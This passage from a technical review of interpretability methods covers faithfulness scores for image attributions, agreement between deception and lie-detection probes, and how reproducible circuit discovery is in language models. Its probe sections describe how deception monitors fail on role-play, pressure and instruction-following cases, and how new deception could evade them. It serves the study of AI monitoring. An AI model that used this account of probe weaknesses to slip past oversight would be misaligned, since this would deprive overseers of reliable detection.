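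Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study to find scores that have a high alpha and correlate weakly with one another. In their example, they discarded scores with an alpha below 0.3. This removes noisy scores, but a high alpha doesn't show that a score measures faithfulness.

Another approach is to change the network. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, suspected that alpha is low because networks behave erratically on images with missing parts. They trained networks on partly masked images, on images with small changes chosen to mislead the network (adversarial examples), and with an objective that reduces overconfidence. They then ranked 12 methods by eight scores on five datasets.

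Combining all three changes raised alpha by 0.083 on average, but adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.013. The effect also varied between scores. On photographs of cars, masked images and the new objective together raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one score and lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. The full combination also reduced accuracy on photographs of birds from 76.6% to 70.0%. Changing the training can therefore make the scores somewhat more reliable, but it produces a different network, so the gain does not help explain a model already in use.

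In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) scored explanations without deletion. They combined four photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class to be explained, and checked whether positive relevance fell on those two. On ImageNet mosaics, alpha for their scores was between 0.49 and 0.85 with ResNet50, a widely used image network, and between 0.52 and 0.67 with the smaller VGG11.

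These values are much higher than those for deletion, but a high alpha can mean little. For mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, sensitivity had an alpha of 0.98 with ResNet50. Sensitivity is the share of relevance on the target photographs that is positive. One of the four methods, B-cos, hardly ever gives negative relevance, so it scores close to 1 whatever the network has learned. The near-perfect agreement probably reflects such properties of the methods. Fresz and colleagues also point out that an explanation of a single relevant pixel could get a perfect score and still be useless.

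### No neutral way to delete a pixel

The replacement value can determine which method scores higher even in a linear model. In the earlier example, $f = 10x_1 + x_2$ at the input (0.1, 5), the gradient ranks $x_1$ first and gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first.

| Meaning of "delete" | Output when $x_1$ goes first | Output when $x_2$ goes first | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 6, 5, 0 | 6, 1, 0 | Gradient times input |
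| Lower the feature by 0.5 | 6, 1, 0.5 | 6, 5.5, 0.5 | Gradient |

Setting features to zero tests their contributions relative to a baseline of zero, while lowering them all by the same amount tests sensitivity. The choice of replacement value therefore still depends on which measurand the analyst wants.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that replacing features with zero favours gradient times input and integrated gradients in any linear model. They also state that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, but their proof of this has a sign error. Positive noise raises the output most for the features with the largest weights, so changing those features first gives the worst deletion score. The claim is correct if the noise is subtracted, and their broader point about replacement values still holds.

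They also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with 11 replacement values, and the deletion ranking changed considerably from one value to another. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images. A combined score, insertion minus deletion, also depended on the replacement value.

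Picard and colleagues propose a separate replacement image for each network, one that produces values close to zero in the layer before the output. It removes more information than other replacements while being a less unusual input for the network. Their measurements of these two properties do not establish that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

Another way to deal with unusual images is retraining, as in ROAR, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy. Gevaert and colleagues object that the new network can learn to use other parts of the image, so ROAR tests which pixels are informative in the data rather than which ones the original network used. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), rankings from ROAR, insertion and deletion usually disagree.

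### When a score can settle a disagreement

A faithfulness score can show which of two explanations better identifies the pixels that lower a given output when replaced with grey, because it tests this directly. It can't show that integrated gradients are right and the gradient is wrong, because the two methods measure different things.

The purpose of the explanation should therefore determine the faithfulness score. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so each of the first two factors gets 2 and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting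 either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. A faithfulness score based on replacing one factor at a time suits a notice meant to help applicants find errors, while Shapley values suit one meant to divide responsibility among the factors.

The analyst should choose the score and replacement value before seeing the results, then repeat the test with other replacement values that suit the same purpose. If the winner changes, the test has not settled the disagreement. The analyst should also compare the methods with random rankings and edge detection, since a score on which edge detection can win is poor evidence about the network. Publishing the share of images on which each method wins also helps, because an average can hide frequent losses.

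Sarpong and Commey recommend using several scores and reporting where they disagree. This helps find conflicts, but a majority vote would combine scores that measure different things. Scores can also share a weakness. The 2025 review describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method that can beat leading methods on existing scores.

Deletion and insertion remain standard scores, even among researchers who know their faults. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) uses both to evaluate a new heatmap method while calling such scores imperfect. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method to do well on both scores. Good scores then show that the training worked, but a fair comparison with other methods requires a test the method was not trained on.

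## Do probes for the same concept agree?

A developer who trains two deception probes on the same model can compare their directions, the scores they give each conversation, or which conversations they classify as deceptive. Probes can agree on classifications while their directions differ greatly, and they can agree on one set of conversations but not on another.

The usual measure for directions is the cosine of the angle between them:

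$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For scores, correlation is usually best, because different probes rarely share a scale. Verdicts are categories, so they can be compared using Cohen's kappa and the counts of inputs flagged by both probes, only the first, only the second, and neither.

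### How three common probes find their directions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, compare three standard methods. Difference-in-means takes the average activations of cases with the concept, $\mu_+$, and subtracts the average of cases without it, $\mu_-$. The covariance-corrected probe multiplies the result by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations within each group:

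$$\theta_{\text{means}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_{\text{cov}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The correction gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot within each group, and more to directions along which they vary little. Logistic regression instead chooses weights that make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is very strong, the regression's direction is close to the difference in means. A weaker penalty lets the direction move away from that difference to fit cases near the boundary.

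Suppose a network has only two units. The first averages 10 points higher in deceptive cases, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The second averages 1 point higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. Difference-in-means gives the direction (10, 1), which relies almost entirely on the first unit. The corrected probe divides each difference by the unit's variance, which gives (2.5, 100) and relies mostly on the second unit. If the units vary independently and normally within each group, and half the cases are deceptive, the two probes compare as follows.

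| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the directions | 0.12 |
| Correlation of scores, all cases | 0.94 |
| Correlation of scores, deceptive cases only | 0.45 |
| Cases with the same verdict | More than 99% |

The directions are 83 degrees apart, but both probes are more than 99% accurate because either unit alone is enough to distinguish the groups. Their scores correlate strongly over all cases mainly because both probes score deceptive cases higher. Among deceptive cases alone, the correlation is much weaker.

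The cosine also depends on how the activations are scaled. If the analyst first divides each unit by its standard deviation, both methods find the same direction.

In an unusual deceptive case, the first unit could be at its honest average and the second at its deceptive average. Difference-in-means would classify this case as honest, while the corrected probe would classify it as deceptive.

### Cosines from 0.02 to 0.85

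Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied what language models do when the developer's system message and the user give incompatible instructions, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain English. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. The table shows the average absolute cosine across layers for each pair of methods.

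| Pair of methods | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means and covariance-corrected | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Difference-in-means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Covariance-corrected and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of 0.30 is therefore far above chance, though the directions are still 73 degrees apart. A cosine of 0.022 is not much above chance, and that cosine has to be positive anyway, because multiplying a vector by an inverse covariance matrix always turns it by less than 90 degrees.

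Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the network has dimensions, so two probes may align because both lie along those directions, even if they don't capture the same concept. Training both probes on shuffled labels would give a better estimate of how much they agree by chance.

The three probes differ in accuracy, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call them "classification-equivalent". On Llama-3.1-8B, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) was 0.81 for difference-in-means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected probe. A classifier given only the type of conflict, which side gave which instruction and how each side phrased it reached 0.80, so difference-in-means detected little beyond these surface features. The most informative comparison is between the other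 two probes, which both did much better.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports closer agreement between difference-in-means and logistic regression, with an average cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.07 for the same pair in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes separated 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 dimensions. Their cosine was about 0.99 in the first layer and fell to about 0.73 in the middle of the network. Each probe had an AUROC of 1 at its best layer. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random case from one group above a random case from the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

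The ease of the task probably explains part of the gap. Nabi's two groups came from different collections of questions, and a classifier that used only their vocabulary was 96% accurate. In the last layer, the groups formed separate clusters along the two directions of greatest variation, so logistic regression could improve little on the difference in means. In the instruction study, much of the variation came from the 41 types of conflict and the different ways of phrasing each instruction, so a probe could improve a lot by giving that variation less weight.

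The studies also differ in the model and the number of examples, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. Fitting both probes to the same activations while varying the penalty and the number of examples would help separate the causes.

The same method can also give similar directions when used on different texts. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) calculated one difference-in-means direction from a model's own answers and another from answers they wrote with templates. In Gemma-3 12B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

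Further training can change the direction too. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.45 for both methods, although probes fitted to the new version still had an AUROC of 1. Developers should therefore recheck a probe after each round of training.

### Weighting the cosine by the data

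Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic regression probes on several kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction. They also included sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They tested each probe on the other kinds of data and asked whether the cosine between two probes predicted how well one would transfer. They compared the ordinary cosine with one weighted by $C$, the covariance matrix of the test data. They call the weighted version Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

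$$\cos_C(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot C w_B}{\sqrt{(w_A \cdot C w_A)(w_B \cdot C w_B)}}$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC on the new data (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, whether or not the probe transferred. A probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world, while one trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of only 0.60 on definitions.

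Ying and colleagues explain that the model has 8,192 dimensions, but their data varied mainly along fewer than 100. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions lower the ordinary cosine but hardly affect the scores. On five types of simulated data, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

The weighted cosine is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. In the two-unit example, it is 0.94.

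This makes the close relationship with transfer less surprising. A probe trained on the test domain separates its cases almost perfectly, so its scores are a good stand-in for the true labels. Another probe whose scores correlate with those scores will usually have a high AUROC. Computing the weighted cosine still requires labelled cases from the test domain to train that domain's probe, and the analyst could use those cases to test transfer directly.

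The weighted cosine is the better measure for monitoring a model because a monitor uses the probe's scores. Its covariance matrix should come from the kind of data the probe will monitor, since a different matrix can change the result. The analyst should also calculate the cosine separately for honest and deceptive cases, because the difference between the groups can otherwise hide disagreement within them, as in the two-unit example.

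Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, so the direction itself matters. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried this on four conflicts in which Llama-3.1-8B normally followed the system message 13% of the time. Adding the average of four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised this to 53%. The covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best but raised the rate only to 16%. A single logistic regression direction fitted to all the conflicts had a high ordinary cosine with the average of the four, but it steered the model less well.

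### Whether a probe finds the same direction twice

Even a single method may find a different direction when the examples change. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this with pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They split 15 topics into two groups, calculated a difference in means from each and took the cosine between the two directions. Keeping each topic in one group prevented shared subject matter from raising the agreement. They did this for 100 random splits in each of four models. The table gives the cosine's range across the models for messages that native speakers wrote, along with the accuracy of logistic regression probes at the same layers.

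| Language | Split-half cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 97% to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 77% to 87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 63% to 74% |

In one model, the Yoruba directions had a cosine of 0.10, but the probe still classified 63% of the messages correctly. Each half contained only about 30 pairs of messages, so directions from the full data would probably be more repeatable.

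Logistic regression directions were less repeatable than difference-in-means directions in all 23 comparisons. For English in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the cosine was 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.86 for difference-in-means. For Hausa in the largest model, the values were 0.15 and 0.61. Said and colleagues had chosen the layers that suited difference-in-means, which probably favoured that method somewhat.

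The reliability ceiling also applies to directions, so these results affect comparisons between methods. With the Hausa figures, two methods fitted to independent samples would have a cosine of at most about √(0.15 × 0.61) = 0.30, even if both estimated the same direction. Probes trained on the same examples can exceed this limit because they share sampling errors. Split-half figures for the instruction study would help show how much of its disagreement is noise.

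A highly repeatable direction can also measure the wrong thing. When the words' activations were combined in one particular way, the most repeatable Yoruba direction in one model had a split-half cosine of 0.94. But its absolute cosine with a direction separating long messages from short ones was 0.997, so it was measuring length rather than sentiment. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where the sentiment and length directions overlapped too much.

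### Deception probes on the same test sets

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared deception probes trained on the same factual sentences but with different instructions. In each training pair, one system prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to deceive. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the prompt pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and forgery. They then correlated the probes' scores on ten test sets for Gemma 2 9B.

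The scores formed groups. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. Another six, including those for concealment and overt lies, averaged 0.53. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. Two developers could therefore use the same method and get different probes because they worded the prompts differently. On a set of lies told under pressure, AUROC was 0.37 with generic prompts and 0.70 with prompts about that type of lie. Natarajan and colleagues chose the better probe after seeing the results, so 0.70 is probably somewhat too high. When they instead used half of each test set to choose the best probe, that probe was also the best on the other half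 in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares five probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on the same data with different methods. Four use either difference-in-means or logistic regression, on either the last word or the average over words. The fifth uses logistic regression with learned weights for the words. The table gives their AUROCs for deception.

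| Probe | Same kind of data as in training | AI Liar | Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, last word | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
| Difference-in-means, average | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last word | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers have identical wording and only the system prompt differs. In Roleplaying, the answers themselves differ. For example, a student who missed a deadline either admits to procrastinating or invents a family emergency. All five probes did much worse on Roleplaying. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, they detected only 1% to 8% of the deceptive ones.

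Similar AUROCs don't show that probes agree on individual cases. The two probes with AUROCs of 0.654 and 0.657 on Roleplaying each correctly order about 65% of all possible pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer. They could order almost all the pairs the same way, or as few as 31% of them.

AUROCs are more informative about agreement when they are near 0 or 1, or far apart. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides such cases. Models answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who would answer falsely, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and existing lie and deception probes were then tested on the answers. The table shows the six probes that did best with the usual prompts, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

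| What the probe learned from | Usual prompts | Same character prompt | False answer more likely | False answer matches character's belief | False answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
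| Role-played honesty and lies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |

With the usual prompts, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The second test removed this clue by placing both answers after the character prompt. The other three tests reversed associations that are common in training data. In the last test, for example, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer had them.

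The last two probes in the table had almost the same AUROC with the usual prompts, and they must have ordered at least 81% of the pairs of true and false answers the same way. With the same character prompt, their AUROCs were 0.328 and 0.901, so they agreed on at most 43% of the pairs. In the instruction-following test, they agreed on at least 83% of the pairs, but both ordered those pairs wrongly.

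Agreement between probes on ordinary data is a poor guide to whether they will agree on harder cases. Some probes that agree on ordinary data give opposite answers on harder cases, while others give the same wrong answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when the model is faithfully playing a character. A probe trained on instructions to deceive may measure something else, such as whether the model is disobeying its instructions.

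Changing the training data can help. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. Their new probe had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on all five tests. Its perfect scores on the last three are unsurprising, since the team had designed the training data to remove those associations, but it also improved on the character tests.

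Ying and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, while a probe trained on all their data types did well on each one. They warn that new kinds of deception could still evade a broadly trained probe.

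## Do circuit analyses of the same behaviour agree?

The usual test case for circuit analysis is indirect object identification (IOI), the earlier example of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Researchers often study it in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model's 144 attention heads move information between words, and its 12 MLP blocks process each word separately. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections, called edges, between these components.

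To find a circuit, the analyst pairs each prompt $x$ with a corrupted prompt $x'$ that has a different answer. The analyst then runs the model on $x$, but replaces what one edge carries with what it carries for $x'$. The edge's score is the change in the output:

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $M_e$ is what edge $e$ carries, and $Y$ is the output, for example the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The analyst averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute averages.

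Testing every edge separately takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, so most analysts estimate the edges' scores instead. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them all at once by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient, much as gradient times input does. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, like integrated gradients. An older method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

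### How small changes in scores produce different circuits

An edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With EAP, which approximates these scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean because the approximation adds more noise.

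Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but the small errors that remain can still change which edges make the cut-off. Suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average scores of 0.50 and 0.48. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts and their errors are independent, an average over 100 prompts will rank the weaker edge higher, and so include it in the circuit, about 29% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.50, this rises to 39%.

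ACDC's results also depend on the order in which it tests edges, because each removal changes the circuit in which it tests the next edge. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled the order of the attention heads within each layer, which is arbitrary. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

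### Reruns and changes of settings

Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits vary in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit using each sample. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

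| What changed | What it tests | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | Repeatability | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New dataset of the same kind | Repeatability | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the prompts | Reproducibility | 0.80 | 0.15 |

For two circuits of 100 edges each, a Jaccard index of 0.56 means about 72 shared edges, and 0.80 means about 89. The Llama circuits were less repeatable than those in GPT-2 small.

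Méloux and colleagues suggest that rewording the prompts changes the general mechanism less than resampling changes the individual edges. The table is weak evidence for this. A new dataset also introduces sampling noise, so it should change the circuit about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The higher figure for new datasets suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, such as size or variety. The paraphrasing average also excludes subject–verb agreement, because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

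Changing the settings sometimes had a much larger effect. For the instruction-following Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement activations. They measured each circuit's overlap with the most central of the seven, the "median circuit". On the greater-than task, two circuits had overlaps below 0.10. One had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, and they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would have been 0.36, so the difference in size explains part of the low overlap. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19.

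On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.07, or one shared edge. But every IOI circuit in this comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so none of them was a good explanation. On subject–verb agreement, no overlap was below 0.53. Reproducibility therefore depends heavily on the task.

### Comparing discovery methods

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components with 15 attention heads from the best-known published circuit. Three versions of EAP found nine or ten of those heads, a Jaccard index of 0.43 to 0.50. ACDC found two. CD-T, which traces contributions forward through the network, found none, although its full circuit preserved the behaviour well.

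CD-T scored zero partly because of how the comparison works. MLP blocks took up 12 of its 15 places, and the published list leaves them out, so its index could not have exceeded 0.11. ACDC was also at a disadvantage, because its own procedure normally determines how many edges to keep.

ACDC did far better than EAP-IG on a different task with different models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and selected single edges rather than whole components. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, compared with 2% to 15% for EAP-IG circuits of the same size. A ranking of discovery methods may therefore not hold for a new task or a new way of defining a circuit.

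*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

This fails a test that Campbell and Fiske proposed for psychological measurements in 1959. As the Mechanistic Validity project's *philosophy of science* page explains, two methods measuring the same thing should agree more closely than one method's measurements of two different things. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlap because they contain many of the same MLP blocks. Disabling the circuit for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. So EAP-IG circuits can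 match across reruns because they contain general-purpose components, which reveal little about how the model performs the task.

Methods that use different kinds of evidence can disagree even more. Mechanistic Validity, which proposes standards for circuit claims, compared an EAP circuit with one based on the structure of the model's weights. In *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, the project reports a Jaccard index of about zero and gives three possible explanations:

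- One of the methods has a flaw.
- The methods detect different real properties. Some components may have the expected weights without affecting the output, while others affect the output but have unusual weights.
- "The subject–verb agreement circuit" is too vague a description, so the methods look for different things under the same name.

The project therefore rates its circuit claims for subject–verb agreement and IOI as "Underdetermined" in *F — How to Run a Convergence Check*. Disabling the components that only the weight-based method selected would help narrow down the cause of the disagreement. If the behaviour changed, EAP must have missed components that affect it. If it didn't, the components might be irrelevant, or others might be compensating for their loss.

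### Would two auditors file the same explanation?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that people need to interpret the outputs. A provider could submit a circuit as evidence, although neither passage mentions circuits. Mahale tested whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements based on circuits.

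The test used indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the discovery method, the replacement activations, the type of corrupted prompt, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance. One discovery method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold, and the median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 4%.

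A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used and how large it was. Two randomly chosen combinations of analysis choices gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, described a widely distributed mechanism in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a sparse mechanism in the late layers. Standardising the metric lowered the disagreement rate to 59%, a larger drop than standardising any other single choice produced.

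Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When only circuits of equal size were compared, the discovered ones still conflicted in 27% of pairs, but the random ones conflicted in 42%, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model. When circuits of different sizes were included, the random ones looked more consistent than the discovered ones, with different statements for 68% of pairs, because a random circuit of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always produces the same statement.

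Under Mahale's proposed rule, a provider would list the defensible choices and report what share of them lead to the filed statement. Even the most lenient version requires 80%, about twice what the most common statement achieved. The rule would spare regulators from having to decide which settings are correct.

The 73% figure probably overstates how often real auditors would disagree, since they would not choose settings at random. Many would use the software's defaults, so their statements would match without being more accurate. About half of the circuits also came from one of the four metrics. The largest limitation is that Mahale studied one small model and one task, and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. The results are a good reason to require this kind of check, but they don't show that circuit evidence about a current high-risk system would fail it.

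### Variation that better methods can reduce

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of the instability comes from the way EAP-IG calculates scores. EAP-IG moves from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ steps and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation $a$ actually changes during that step:

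$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose two steps have gradients of 3 and 1, and the activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the first. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, while CEAP gives 3 because the gradient was 3 when the activation changed.

Researchers tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from a larger set. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

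Another approach is to keep only the components that survive resampling. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, search for a circuit in what remains, and count each component's appearances as votes. They leave a component undecided if the votes are not clear enough. Decisions to include or exclude the other components are statistically guaranteed to stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. For example, if each prompt has a 90% chance of being deleted and a decision needs more than 95% of the votes, the guarantee covers any five additions, removals or substitutions. On language tasks, the method produced circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and equal or better accuracy. The guarantee improves repeatability, but it doesn't cover a change of settings or discovery method.

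Wu and colleagues consider a different kind of variation largely harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can have a terrible score on a single prompt, because the usual measure divides by the size of the model's own response:

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

$Q$ is how much the output changes between the corrupted prompt and the original. If $Q$ is 0.01 for the model and 0.03 for the circuit, unfaithfulness is 2, although the two values differ by only 0.02. If the values are 1.00 and 0.90, unfaithfulness is 0.10, although the difference is five times as large. Across the tasks studied, extreme scores usually came from prompts where the corruption barely changed the model's output. This makes the scores less alarming, but it doesn't affect whether two analysts find the same circuit.

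Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about rephrasing. They found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, and the prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Averaging over a mixture of templates can hide this split, which may be why Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable circuits under paraphrasing. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

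### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data and better scoring would not produce a single answer if several circuits can support the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small with a search that penalised edges from a circuit already found. They required each circuit to work with all other edges set to zero. Two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both produced the right name every time but shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

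Neither circuit acted as a backup for the other. When the researchers removed either one from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though most of the other circuit remained. The search had favoured circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour. The shared edges may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere when one circuit is missing.

There is also some evidence of a common core. In 20 searches without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, which would be practically impossible by chance. Chen and colleagues also extracted three edges that were common to several circuits and achieved 87% accuracy alone. When they banned all three, they could no longer find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they could still find one for each of the two orders in which the names appear. The core therefore seems to matter most when one circuit has to handle both orders.

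The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. With a method called Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when they only had to favour the right one of two names, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The first requirement is easier, so many different circuits can meet it.

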